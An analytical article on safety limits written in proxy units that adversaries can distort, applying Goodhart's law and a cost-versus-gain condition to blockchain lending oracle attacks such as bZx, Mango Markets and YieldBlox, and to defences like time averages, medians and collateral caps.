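# Safety limits stated in units that an adversary can distort

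## What a safety limit measures and how the measurement can fail

A safety limit is a rule that stops an activity, restricts it or attaches duties to it once a measured quantity crosses a stated value. Lenders, stock exchanges, banks, software companies and lawmakers write such rules. Most cap something easy to count, such as dollars or computing operations, as a proxy for a harm that is much harder to count.

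Nostra, a lending program on a blockchain, capped each loan at a fixed share of the market value of the borrower's collateral. In September 2026, someone pushed up the reported price of a little-traded crypto token and borrowed about $3.5 million against roughly $421 worth of it. According to the reconstruction in Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), the program used a price about 8,300 times too high, which put the loan within the limit.

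### The parts of a limit

The quantity of concern is what the limit exists to control. For a lender, it is debt that nobody will repay. Since that is hard to measure directly, the lender writes the limit in a proxy unit, dollars of collateral value. An instrument produces the reading that the program compares with the limit. Nostra's instrument was a price oracle, a service that reports an asset's price to a program on a blockchain. The stated value is the fixed share, and the response is the program's refusal to lend more. For a speed limit, the quantity of concern is road deaths, the proxy unit is kilometres per hour, the instrument is a camera, the stated value is 50 and the response is a fine.

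Safety limits use a proxy when the harm can't be measured directly in time to prevent it. Unpaid debt shows up only after the borrower has gone, too late for a limit on it to help. A price is available within seconds and costs almost nothing to look up. Two people who look it up get the same number, so a program or a court can act on it without first deciding what the borrower intended. Training-compute thresholds, which put extra legal duties on AI developers who use more than a set number of computing operations to train a model, appeal to lawmakers for similar reasons. A developer can estimate the operations before the model exists, when nobody can yet test it for dangerous capabilities.

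These advantages don't guarantee that the reading follows the harm, so a careful designer leaves a margin for error. The lender's fixed share provides one. Write α for the share, V for what the collateral would really fetch and R for the reading. The borrower can take up to αR, and the collateral covers the loan as long as αR is no larger than V. The reading can therefore exceed the true value by a factor of up to 1/α before the lender is exposed. With a share of 75%, the price can be a third too high without loss, a margin that is generous for ordinary noise but far too small for a factor of 8,300.

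### Four failures, and two that need no adversary

An adversary can separate the reading from the harm, or exploit the link between the reading and the response, in four ways.

- A false reading is a reading that someone has moved while the quantity of concern has stayed where it was. A tenant holds an ice pack against the thermostat, and the boiler heats a room that is already warm.
- An undercounted route is a way of causing the quantity of concern that the proxy unit misses or counts at too low a rate. The airline weighs suitcases, so a passenger boards with ten kilos of books in a coat.
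- Splitting means dividing an activity so that each measured part stays under a limit that the whole would exceed. A manager who may sign for $5,000 buys a $9,000 machine on two invoices.
- Deliberate triggering means driving a reading to the limit on purpose in order to gain from the response. A pupil who has not revised sets off the fire alarm.

Nostra's loss came from a false reading. An adversary can also trigger a limit deliberately, in which case the limit responds as designed and the response itself does the damage. Many blockchain lenders automatically sell a borrower's collateral once its value drops below a threshold, and Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *From Means to Medians*, points out that an outsider may find it profitable to push the price down and force the sale. *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025) (DeFi is decentralised finance, or financial services that run as programs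 on blockchains) sets out that attack as a theorem, right after the one in which a borrower inflates the price. Designers face a trade-off between the two attacks, because a stricter threshold catches bad loans sooner but also reduces how far someone has to push the price to force a sale.

Readings can also go wrong without an adversary. An honest error is a fault in the instrument or in the way people use it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of wind gauges that read low once the wind exceeds what they were designed for. Nostra may be another example. In March 2025, eighteen months before the attack, its oracle overstated the value of two other crypto tokens roughly threefold. Nostra paused borrowing against them and admitted that it had no fallback source. Rekt treats this as a different mechanism from the later attack. A threefold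 error, even an honest one, would have exceeded the margin of a lender with a 75% share.

Drift is slower, and it can happen while every reading is accurate. A lift's limit of eight persons is based on an assumed weight per person. If people grow heavier over forty years, eight of them will strain the cable more than the engineer intended, even when the count is correct.

Engineers deal with unintentional error by calibrating the instrument and adding a margin, and with drift by periodically revising the stated value. Both remedies extrapolate from past readings, but an adversary chooses the size and timing of the error, so the worst reading of the last ten years is a poor guide to the worst one somebody could arrange.

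### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for this family of problems, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to use some measure of the money supply as a more manageable intermediate target. Each country tended to choose the measure that had, until then, had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, called the British experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper from that time reprinted as Goodhart (1984).

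In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry on the phrase, Goodhart concedes that some loosening was to be expected, since the disturbances of 1973–74 included the oil shock and the property boom and bust. The surprise was that the breakdowns looked most extreme among the measures that central banks had picked as targets. At a 1975 conference in Sydney, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on "just some limited empirical observation". Most people now know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

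The comparison between targeted and untargeted measures makes the remark persuasive, but it is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. The central banks had chosen the measures with the best track records. The best track records are always partly luck, so those measures would be expected to decline the most even if nobody had tried to influence them.

Manheim and Garrabrant call that effect regressional Goodhart, the first of four variants they distinguish. Suppose the reading M equals the true value G plus random noise, and G and the noise are both bell-shaped and equally spread out. A case that reads four units above the mean then has an expected true value only two units above the mean, because selecting high readings also selects high noise. The size of the effect depends on the shape of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through the same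 model and finds only a weak effect when the noise is bell-shaped. If extreme errors are common enough (the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of the true value), the relationship reverses at the top even though the model has no adversary, and among the highest readings a higher reading goes with a lower true value.

In the extremal variant, people push a proxy beyond the range in which anyone checked it, as with the gauge in a gale. In the causal variant, the regulator's own action changes the relationship between the proxy and what it stands for, just as building enough windmills on a windy ridge makes the ridge less windy. In the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals makes the proxy fail.

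Manheim and Garrabrant describe the problem in a form very close to a safety limit. Their regulator cannot see the goal G(s) for a state of the world s, so it permits s only if a proxy M(s) reaches a threshold c. A cap reverses the inequality. They divide the adversarial variant into two types. In adversarial misalignment, an agent knows which metric the regulator will select on and acts beforehand so that the regulator's selection serves the agent's goal. Cobra effects arise when the regulator offers an incentive, which makes the agent's new goal its old goal plus the regulator's metric. The agent then looks for a cause Y of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the metric. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

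That last idea explains why some limits work for years and then fail soon after they begin to matter: nobody had a reason to distort Y until then. A thin market in an obscure crypto token is such a Y. Adversarial misalignment fairly describes deliberate triggering, in which the adversary uses the regulator's response as a tool.

The scheme is less help to someone who has to build a limit. Its notation treats the proxy M(s) as a direct function of the state of the world, with no sensor, price feed or accountant in between. It therefore doesn't distinguish between a person who trades in the market an oracle takes its prices from, a company that reports its own figures and an intruder who rewrites the meter's software, although a designer would need quite different means to stop each one. Manheim evidently saw the gap. His *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* calls the adversarial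 part incomplete and too centred on one regulator facing one agent, and Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, adds input spoofing and direct hacking. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also objects that the adversarial category is extremely broad compared with the others.

The other omission is the resources an agent needs to move the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant write that Goodhart effects matter in proportion to the power that agents direct at the proxy, but in their models moving it takes no resources.

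### What the distortion costs and what it unlocks

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model the cost of distorting a measurement. They consider a published scoring formula of the kind that lenders use for consumer credit. Each applicant can shift a recorded trait by an amount a, and in the simplest case pays ca²/2 to do so, where c sets how expensive the trait is to fake. If the formula awards β points for each unit of the trait, the applicant gains βa, and the best choice is a = β/c. People therefore distort a trait more when the formula gives it more weight, and less when it is expensive to fake. The score rises by β²/c, so doubling the weight quadruples the bias. Because the statistician in the model knows c, they can subtract the inflation in advance and make the predictions accurate again, but applicants still pay to distort their data and gain nothing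 by it.

A limit has an edge where a score has a slope. Distorting the reading by a little usually brings nothing, and then, just past the stated value, it brings everything. Let C be the lowest cost at which an adversary can move the reading far enough, and U the value of what the distortion unlocks. A limit deters a self-interested adversary only if

C > U.

Suppose the distortion costs $50,000. If it lets the adversary take $40,000, the adversary loses $10,000 and has no reason to try. If it lets the adversary take $5 million, the profit is $4.95 million. The instrument and its accuracy on an ordinary day are the same in both cases. So nobody can call a price feed secure without knowing how much money depends on it, and a limit can become unsafe with no change to its design because the business that relies on it has grown.

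In the best-known case, a trader used $10 million to move the price that the lending platform Mango Markets relied on, and borrowed over $116 million, according to Hernando-Veciana. Even if all $10 million counts as lost, U was more than eleven times C.

C includes everything the adversary gives up, including trading losses, fees, the real value of any collateral left behind, and the expected penalty. A one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine adds $100,000 to C, which is one reason the same limit may hold where borrowers can be identified and fail where they are anonymous. Hernando-Veciana divides the cost of moving a single price into a variable part, which rises with the size of the distortion, and a fixed part, which the manipulator pays for each price moved. He then judges a benchmark by the minimum total cost of shifting it by a given amount. That minimum is hard to establish because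 a designer can estimate the cost only of attacks they have thought of, and the adversary needs to find just one that is cheaper. *A Survey of DeFi Security* (2022) makes the same comparison of cost with benefit, and warns that technical methods alone cannot measure the cost because it depends on the social situation.

Designers can change either side of the inequality. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026), for example, considers raising C. In its model, high enough trading fees on an exchange eliminate the profit from manipulating prices there. The paper presents this as benefiting everyone, since the fees also reward the people who supply the exchange with funds, but that seems overstated because ordinary traders pay the fees too.

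The condition fails against people who want to cause damage rather than make a profit. A hostile state or a vindictive former employee gains nothing from what the limit protects and may attack at a loss. Someone who has bet on the lender's collapse does want money, but it comes from the bet, which the designer's estimate of U does not include. To deter such people, C has to exceed what they can afford, which is much harder to achieve than exceeding what they can steal.

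An adversary may be able to borrow C, so a limit isn't safe just because few people have $50 million. On blockchains anyone can take out a flash loan, which requires no collateral because the borrower draws and repays it within a single transaction. The adversary's cost is then the fees. Hernando-Veciana reports the view that flash loans can make the variable cost negligible, while the fixed cost of getting transactions into the right order may stay large. He also notes a dissenting argument that variable costs are likelier to persist if the oracle uses prices from the end of each block of transactions. Some adversaries don't need a loan. Rekt found no flash loan in the Nostra case, and Harrison (2026), in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*, describes the person who drained another lender that August as well capitalised.

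Finally, C has to be the adversary's own cost, and other people often pay. The manager with the two invoices, for example, is spending the employer's money. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) calculates the cost for a different kind of attack, in which somebody bribes miners, who run the computers that process a blockchain's transactions. Suppose miners together earn a reward of R in each period, the attack lasts T periods, and a collapse of the currency would destroy future income worth v periods of reward. A miner with a fraction f of the computing power loses at most (T + v)fR by joining in. A miner with 1% of the power therefore considers only 1% of the miners' total loss, and the calculation leaves out the losses of everyone who merely holds the currency. Blockchain lending has the same feature. The program cannot make anyone repay, so the pool of depositors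 bears the uncovered debt, as *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* notes.

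## Borrowing limits in dollars that depend on a price feed

A blockchain lender usually doesn't know who its borrowers are and has no practical way to sue them, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, put the collateral at 125% to 150% of the amount borrowed. A program calculates how much each person may borrow, and no loan officer reviews the result.

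Suppose a borrower deposits 1,000 units of a crypto token. The program counts them and looks up the price, which the oracle reports as $2. It multiplies quantity by price to get $2,000, applies the permitted share, say 75%, and releases any loan up to $1,500. With q for the quantity, p for the reported price and α for the share, the rule is

loan ≤ α × q × p.

The quantity of collateral is certain because the program holds it, and the designers fixed in advance the share of its value that can be borrowed. Only the price comes from outside. Programs on a blockchain can't directly access market data from outside it, so somebody has to publish a price where they can read it. If that price is twice what it should be, the dollar limit is also twice as high, and nothing else in the rule would reveal the error.

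A borrower who puts up $2,000 in crypto tokens to borrow $1,500 loses $500 by defaulting. A sufficiently inflated price reverses that incentive. If the oracle reports $10 per token when the true price is $2, the program will lend $7,500 against the same collateral, and the borrower does best by keeping the money. The lender's depositors have then in effect paid $7,500 for $2,000 worth of tokens. Automatically selling the collateral can't recover the loss, because the sale brings in at most $2,000 once the price returns to $2.

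### How a trade moves the price

DeFi projects try to avoid relying on trusted third parties, so a lending program often takes its price from an exchange on the same blockchain. On many of these exchanges, people trade against a pool of two currencies rather than with a listed buyer or seller, and the ratio between the two amounts sets the price. In the simplest design, every trade must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged.

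Qin and colleagues use the example of a pool that holds 10 units each of two currencies, A and B. The pool keeps the product of the two amounts at 100, and one B initially costs one A. A trader who puts in 10 A can take out 5 B, since 20 × 5 is also 100. The trader has paid 2 A for each B, but the pool now holds 20 A and 5 B, so the next small purchase costs 4 A per B. An oracle that reads this pool will report that B has quadrupled in value. If the pool had held 100 of each, the same 10 A would have moved the price only to about 1.21.

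The trader has overpaid for B, which normally protects the price reading. B now costs much more in this pool than elsewhere, so other people sell B into the pool, which pushes the price back down at the first trader's expense. Anyone who wants to keep the price up has to keep spending money on B for as long as they need the false reading.

### Flash loans

Flash loans remove the need for money, and they also shut out the other traders.

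A blockchain transaction can contain many steps, and either all of them take effect or none does. A flash lender can therefore offer its entire pool of funds without collateral, because the loan is cancelled if the borrower doesn't repay it by the end of the same transaction. Unless the code is faulty, the lender takes no risk of default and can charge very little. In 2020 Aave, a large lending program, charged 0.09% and had more than $1 billion available. Anyone who could pay the transaction fee, typically a few dollars, could borrow all of it.

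Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 flash loans from Aave between 8 January and 20 September 2020. Most of the activity was ordinary business, such as paying off other people's risky loans in return for the collateral or profiting from price gaps between exchanges. In July 2020, for example, somebody borrowed about $2 million in one dollar-linked crypto token, swapped it for another and back, and made a profit of $16,182.

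An adversary trying to distort the price may benefit even more from the isolation than from the free capital, because nobody else can act in the middle of a transaction. Qin and colleagues compare this to holding a lock on every market involved until the last step is complete. Traders who would normally sell into an inflated price can do so only afterwards, when the loan has already gone out. If the attempt fails, the blockchain reverses the trades and the adversary loses only the fee.

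Qin and colleagues don't call flash loans themselves malicious or benign, but describe them as a mechanism that accelerates attacks. They suggest two signs of a malicious flash loan: the borrower gains from a distorted state that the transaction itself created, and the gain comes from other people's losses. The first sign is closer to the idea of a false reading. The second alone would be too broad, since traders often profit at someone else's expense.

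### bZx, February 2020

On 18 February 2020, somebody used a flash loan to attack bZx, a lending and trading program on the Ethereum blockchain. They put up sUSD, a crypto token designed to follow the US dollar, as collateral and borrowed ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency. bZx took its sUSD price from two exchanges on the blockchain, Uniswap and Kyber. Before the transaction, one ETH bought 268.30 sUSD.

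The adversary took a flash loan of 7,500 ETH from bZx itself and spent 900 of it on sUSD in those two markets. Both were small; the Uniswap pool held about 880 ETH, less than an eighth of the loan. The purchases raised the price of sUSD until one ETH bought only 108.44 sUSD. The adversary bought most of the collateral at the old rate on a third market, which bZx's oracle did not use. The adversary then deposited 1,099,841 sUSD, and bZx lent 6,799 ETH against it.

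bZx required collateral worth one and a half times the loan, so the permitted share was two-thirds.

| | At the false price | At the undistorted price |
|---|---|---|
| sUSD per ETH | 108.44 | 268.30 |
| Value of 1,099,841 sUSD | 10,142 ETH | 4,099 ETH |
| Largest loan at two-thirds of that value | 6,762 ETH | 2,733 ETH |

bZx lent about two and a half times the 2,733 ETH that the undistorted price would have allowed. On these figures, the loan was slightly larger than even the false price would allow, but the difference hardly matters.

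After repaying the flash loan, the adversary kept 2,381 ETH. Qin and colleagues put this at about $634,900, although the exchange rate they quote for that day would make it nearer $674,000. The transaction fee was $118.79. bZx's lenders lost about 2,700 ETH, roughly 319 more than the adversary gained. The adversary overpaid by that difference when buying sUSD on Uniswap and Kyber, so it was the cost of distorting the price feed. Spending 319 ETH to extract 2,700 fails the test of cost against gain by a wide margin, and the adversary didn't have to own the 319 ETH beforehand.

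bZx had taken a precaution. Of the two exchange prices, it used the one less generous to the borrower, 108.44 instead of Uniswap's 106.05. That would have been useful if one market had gone wrong by itself. Here the same person had moved both, and the more cautious price was still false by a factor of almost two and a half.

Three days earlier, bZx had failed in a different way. A trader opened a large bet with borrowed money, and to fill it, bZx bought a bitcoin-linked crypto token at about three times its market price. bZx's lenders lost about 2,331 ETH. The position owed more than it was worth as soon as it opened, and the code contained a check that would have rejected it. But the program did not invoke the check properly, so it never ran, and a better price feed would not have helped.

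### Mango Markets, October 2022

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform that ran as a program on a blockchain. Its price feed, called an oracle, took the price of MNGO, the platform's own crypto token, from three exchanges. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg deposited about $5 million and, in about half an hour, withdrew over $100 million, according to the court opinion in the later criminal case.

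Eisenberg borrowed against MNGO perpetuals rather than MNGO itself. A perpetual is a contract with no expiry date that gains or loses value as the price of an asset moves. It has two sides, and whatever one gains the other loses. Normally two different people hold them, and the loser's collateral pays the winner. Eisenberg traded with himself, so he held both. When he bought MNGO on the three exchanges, the reported price rose, and one side of the contract showed an enormous gain while the other showed an equal loss. The platform lent against the gain. The loss fell on an account with far too little money to cover it, which Eisenberg could abandon.

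Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that $110 million was taken, while Hernando-Veciana reports over $116 million taken using $10 million. Even the least favourable combination, just over $100 million for $10 million, gives a return of about ten to one.

Unlike the bZx adversary, Eisenberg risked his own money and worked over many minutes. During that time, any MNGO holder could have sold to him at the inflated price, and each sale would have made that price more expensive to maintain. He succeeded because too little MNGO came up for sale in half an hour to stop him. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports that he returned about $67 million under a settlement with the platform's governing body.

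### YieldBlox, February 2026

By 2026 lending programs had more elaborate defences, but one of them still failed. The YieldBlox community ran a loan pool on Blend, a lending program on the Stellar blockchain. The pool accepted USTRY, a crypto token that represents US Treasury securities and was worth about $1.05. On 22 February an adversary got the oracle to report a price of $106.73.

Blockaid's *73% Quarantined* explains how this happened. Blockaid sells blockchain monitoring and took part in the response, so its praise for its own contribution deserves some caution, but its explanation of the failure is specific and coherent. The oracle averaged trades on Stellar's exchange over 300-second windows, giving larger trades more weight. USTRY hardly ever traded, and the exchange had no other offers to buy or sell it when one trade went through at around a hundred times the usual price, so that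 trade dominated the average.

Blend had a second safeguard, a check that rejected any price that differed by more than 10% from the price in the preceding window. A jump from $1.05 to $106.73 would fail this check, but the false price lasted for two windows. In the second window, the program compared $106.73 with $106.73, found no change and accepted it.

A rule of this sort tests whether a price is steady, which is little evidence that the price is right. A false price passes if it holds for five more minutes. Comparing each new price with the last accepted one would have kept rejecting $106.73, but it would also keep rejecting a correct price after a real 11% fall, leaving the lender with an outdated value until somebody stepped in.

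The adversary borrowed about 61.2 million XLM, Stellar's own currency, and $1 million in a dollar-linked crypto token, about $10.2 million in all. Blend measures a position's safety by its health factor, the ratio of the debt its collateral can support to the debt owed. A position above 1 counts as sound, and this one was at 1.0985. If the same collateral had been priced at $1.05, the health factor would have been roughly 0.01, or about one cent of support for each dollar of debt.

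The operators of Stellar's main validators, the computers that confirm transactions, froze most of the money. XLM has no issuer who can freeze it, so the operators agreed to reject any transaction from the accounts that Blockaid and others had identified. That immobilised about 48 million XLM, worth some $7.3 million. It worked because a small group of operators could coordinate faster than the adversary could move the funds, and because they were willing to decide whose transactions to refuse. Many people use blockchains so that nobody has that power. The freeze did not fix the borrowing limit, which had already allowed the loan.

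### What made each price cheap to move

Each of these lenders had some protection against a bad price. bZx used the more cautious of two prices, Mango's oracle used three exchanges, and Blend combined an average with a check on sudden changes. These precautions would have helped against accidental errors, because a broken feed usually affects one source and a mistyped order usually disappears by the next reading. But an adversary can move every source, or hold the false price in place until it passes the check.

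The false readings were cheap to produce for different reasons. At bZx, the markets were small relative to the sums anyone could borrow for a single transaction, and other traders had no chance to intervene. The price at Mango was harder to move. Doing so took millions of dollars and carried some risk, but the platform would lend so much against the result that the expense was worth it. The USTRY market had almost no trading, and with no other orders in place, the price was whatever the last trader chose to pay.

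Thin trading also has little to do with how sound an asset is. USTRY represents US Treasury securities, which are among the most widely held assets in the world, and $106.73 was an absurd price to anyone who knew that. But the oracle measured USTRY trades on one exchange, so the market in the underlying securities did not affect its reading.

Lending a smaller share of the collateral's reported value protects a lender only if something else limits how far the price can be distorted. To avoid a loss with a price 2.47 times too high, bZx would have had to lend no more than 40% of the reported value instead of two-thirds, which is strict but conceivable. The YieldBlox pool would have had to lend less than 1%, and hardly anyone would lock up $100 to borrow $1. Two ways to limit the distortion are to average prices over longer periods and to cap the quantity of each kind of collateral.

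### United States v. Eisenberg

Prosecutors charged Eisenberg with commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. They could not charge him with breaking into Mango Markets, because its program had worked as written. Bloomberg Law calls the case the first in the US tied to cryptocurrency manipulation. A jury convicted him on all three counts in April 2024, but the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned the verdict on 23 May 2025 for two unrelated reasons.

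The judge vacated both commodities convictions because of improper venue, without finding that the trades were lawful. The US government has to try a criminal case in a district with a sufficient connection to the crime. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge found that the evidence did not tie these two offences closely enough to New York, where the trial took place. The Justice Department then had to decide whether to prosecute them again.

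The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement to the platform. Mango had no terms of service and no rule against what he did. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge found no evidence that the platform made users promise to repay, or that its "borrow" function carried any obligation. The button could as well have been labeled "access collateral". The government also argued that Eisenberg implied that his collateral was valuable when he pressed the button. The judge rejected this argument because "the platform automatically measured the actual value of his collateral".

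Prosecutors appealed, and in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 they accused the judge of ignoring critical evidence. They argued that borrowing plainly means taking something intending to return it. They added that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero until they repaid, and that fraud does not require a written contract in any case. They also argued that the blockchain made no difference, because banks use programs to approve loans too, and people controlled Mango's program and could pause it, as they did once they noticed what Eisenberg had done.

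The user guide is good evidence that loans on Mango were real loans, but weaker evidence that Eisenberg broke the rules when he borrowed, because the platform calculated the health ratio from the same oracle price. His position met the requirement while that price was high and failed it only after the price fell, which also happens to honest borrowers when markets fall.

The comparison with a bank's software is also inexact. A loan applicant normally states an income and signs the form, so a false figure is the applicant's own statement, whereas Eisenberg entered no figure for the value of his collateral. His case is closer to that of a homeowner who arranges for a friend to buy the house next door at triple its value, then asks for a mortgage. The bank's valuer looks up recent sales and overvalues the homeowner's house. The bank makes a bad loan even though the valuer made no mistake and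 the homeowner said nothing about the price.

That example also shows what is wrong with the judge's premise. Mango's program applied a formula to a price from three exchanges rather than measuring the collateral's actual value, and the price was high for half an hour because Eisenberg was buying. A lender needs to know what it could recover if the borrower left, and if Eisenberg left with the loan, the buying that held up the price would stop. This is true even if MNGO had no value other than what people would pay, which would be his best reply. By contrast, an sUSD should be worth about a dollar, and a USTRY follows Treasury securities.

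The judge might have accepted that the platform badly overvalued the collateral and still acquitted Eisenberg because he never described it. Similarly, a person who leans on a shop's scale makes the reading wrong without stating anything about the weight of the goods. Whether Eisenberg's conduct amounted to a false statement is a question of law, and the oracle's accuracy has limited bearing on it.

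The acquittal gave only limited support to the idea that "code is law", meaning that people may do anything a blockchain program allows. DL News describes it as a rare court victory for that idea, but WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court did not treat Mango's code as relevant to whether Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges were lawful. It judged those trades by their effect on the wider market. They produced the false reading that defeated the limit, so Mango's own rules did not protect that part of the scheme.

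Given the judge's reasoning on wire fraud, a lender could add an inexpensive safeguard to its terms by requiring every borrower to declare that they have not traded to influence the price of their collateral. Someone in Eisenberg's position would then have to make a false statement to get the loan, which would give prosecutors the element that the judge found missing. The threat of prosecution would deter only borrowers whom the authorities can identify.

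## Protecting the price: averages, several sources and caps on quantity

Legal threats do little to restrain anonymous borrowers, so lenders have to make the price harder to distort or limit the damage a distorted price can cause. They average the price over time, compare several sources and reject sudden jumps. They also cap how much of an asset they accept as collateral or lend.

### Averages over time

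To produce a time-weighted average, an exchange's program keeps a running total S. At each update it adds the price multiplied by the number of seconds for which that price stood. An oracle reads the total at two moments, t₀ and t₁, and calculates

average price = (S₁ − S₀) / (t₁ − t₀).

Suppose a crypto token trades at $2 on a blockchain that adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and the oracle averages the price over 30 minutes, or 150 blocks. If somebody pushes the price to $200 for one block, the average is (149 × 2 + 200) / 150, or $3.32. Averaging reduces a hundredfold error to 66%, but a lender with a permitted share of 75% can tolerate an error of only a third. Averaging over an hour lowers the reading to $2.66, just within that limit.

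Averaging also removes the advantages of a flash loan. *SoK* (2021), a survey of decentralised finance, describes the cost of moving a pool's instantaneous price as near zero and advises against using that price as an oracle. To move an average, an adversary has to keep the price false from one block to the next. By then the flash loan has ended, and other people can sell at the false price.

How much it costs then depends on the depth of the market, meaning how much money stands ready to trade near the current price. Angeris and Chitra (2020), in *Improved Price Oracles*, showed that under fairly general conditions people profit by trading a pool's price back into line with a larger reference market. Zbandut and Goldstein (2026), in *Vault as a credit instrument*, summarise the consequence: an averaged price resists manipulation only as well as the depth of the pool allows. Müller, Moumeni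 and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, put a formula to it. If a pool of the simple constant-product kind holds y dollars on its dollar side, moving its price by a factor r costs

y × (√r + 1/√r − 2),

counting whatever the manipulator bought at its undistorted price. The small pool of 10 A and 10 B described earlier fits this. Quadrupling its price costs 10 × (2 + ½ − 2) = 5 A, exactly what the trader overpaid. In a pool with $1 million on the dollar side, doubling the price costs about $121,000, a tenfold rise $1.48 million and a hundredfold rise $8.1 million. Ten times the depth means ten times the cost, but ten times the distortion costs much less than ten times as much.

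Averages are also slow to reflect real price changes. Suppose the crypto token in the example falls from $2 to $1 overnight and stays there. Ten minutes after the fall, the 30-minute average is still $1.67, and the lender will release $1.25 against collateral worth $1. For the first twenty minutes, anyone can buy at the new price and borrow more than they paid, without manipulating anything. Designers can reduce this delay. *Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that estimates a median over the window instead of a mean, using 4.13 million exchange prices from 2022 and 2023. Compared with a time-weighted average, it cut the delay by 49.3% and the average error by 15.3%. It can't remove the delay, since any method that waits for more readings before accepting a change will be slow to accept a real one. *ACon²* (2022) adds that even a long window is cheaper to manipulate for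 someone who colludes with miners.

An average also protects only the numbers that go into it. The crypto token sDOLA is a share in a savings pool of DOLA, which follows the dollar. LlamaLend, the lending program of the exchange Curve, valued sDOLA by multiplying the market price of DOLA by the number of DOLA behind each share. It averaged the price but used the current value for the number of DOLA.

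On 2 March 2026, somebody exploited the second figure. According to a post-mortem by LlamaRisk, a group that assesses risk for lending programs, the attacker used flash loans to buy and redeem most of the sDOLA, which cut the number of shares from 11.77 million to 1.16 million. The attacker then donated 190,777 DOLA to the savings pool. With so few shares left, the donation raised the value of each by 13.79%, from 1.189 to 1.353 DOLA. The same donation would have added less than 2% if it had been spread over the original number of shares.

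The new share price was accurate, since anyone who still held sDOLA could redeem it at that rate, but the way LlamaLend used the price harmed borrowers. As a loan nears its limit, the program gradually converts the collateral into crvUSD, the crypto token it lends. The adversary's purchases had triggered this conversion for all the loans. The program valued the converted collateral by how much sDOLA it would buy back, so a higher sDOLA price made each loan look weaker. The adversary paid off 27 loans and took the collateral. The borrowers lost about 822,475 crvUSD, of which the adversary kept roughly $245,000 after costs.

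This was deliberate triggering, unusual in that a rising price set it off. LlamaRisk recommends averaging the share price as well and capping its movement within one block. The oracle's source code already contained a warning that it suited only assets whose share price a donation could not affect.

### Several sources

The median doesn't depend on how extreme an outlier is. If five sources report $1.99, $2.00, $2.01, $2.02 and $200, the mean is about $41.60 and the median is $2.01. An adversary has to corrupt three of the five sources to control the median.

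Müller and colleagues compare medians with means of pool prices, weighted in proportion to each pool's depth. For small distortions the mean is more expensive to move, because the adversary has to push the price in all the pools rather than just enough of them to make up half the weight. The mean can become much weaker when the distortion is large, since pushing one pool's price further and further gets relatively cheap. This seems to me a good reason to prefer the median, because a lender's margin already absorbs small errors.

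The number of price sources matters less than the combined depth of the pools they report on. If five pools each hold $200,000 on the dollar side and nobody trades between them, an adversary can control the median by moving three, which have a combined depth of $600,000. If other traders keep all five prices aligned at no cost, Müller and colleagues show that the adversary has to move against the combined depth of $1 million, whichever symmetric formula the designer uses to combine the prices. Using five sources that all report on the same thin pool does not increase that pool's depth.

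Venus, a lending program on BNB Chain, compared two price feeds and did not act on a price when they disagreed. On 15 March 2026, somebody began buying large amounts of THE, the exchange Thena's crypto token, which had been trading at about $0.26. According to *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem*, published on Venus's forum, one feed jumped to nearly $4 and the check rejected the price for about 37 minutes. The buyer kept buying on several exchanges until both feeds agreed on a higher price, which the check accepted. Venus ended up valuing THE at about $0.51. Different operators ran the two feeds, but the same person could move the markets behind both.

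A thin market that supplies a price can cause trouble without an adversary if borrowers also have to sell there. During a sell-off on 31 January and 1 February 2026, LlamaLend borrowers sold their collateral in fxSAVE, another interest-bearing crypto token, to repay their loans. *fxSAVE Market Action Response* explains that the main route for these sales ran through the small pool that supplied LlamaLend's price. Each sale lowered that price, which made other loans look weaker and forced more sales. The replacement oracle uses deeper pools and takes the value of fxSAVE from its share price, but it might not immediately reflect a failure of fxSAVE itself.

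Obscure assets most need independent price sources but tend to have the fewest. *ACon²* notes that the people who run price feeds for Chainlink, a large oracle network, have little incentive to cover minor assets. Bonzo Lend, a lending program on the Hedera network, had two oracle providers for its main assets but only one, Supra, for the crypto token SAUCE, according to QuillAudits' *Bonzo Finance $9.05M Oracle Verifier Zero-Signature Exploit (Explained)* (2026).

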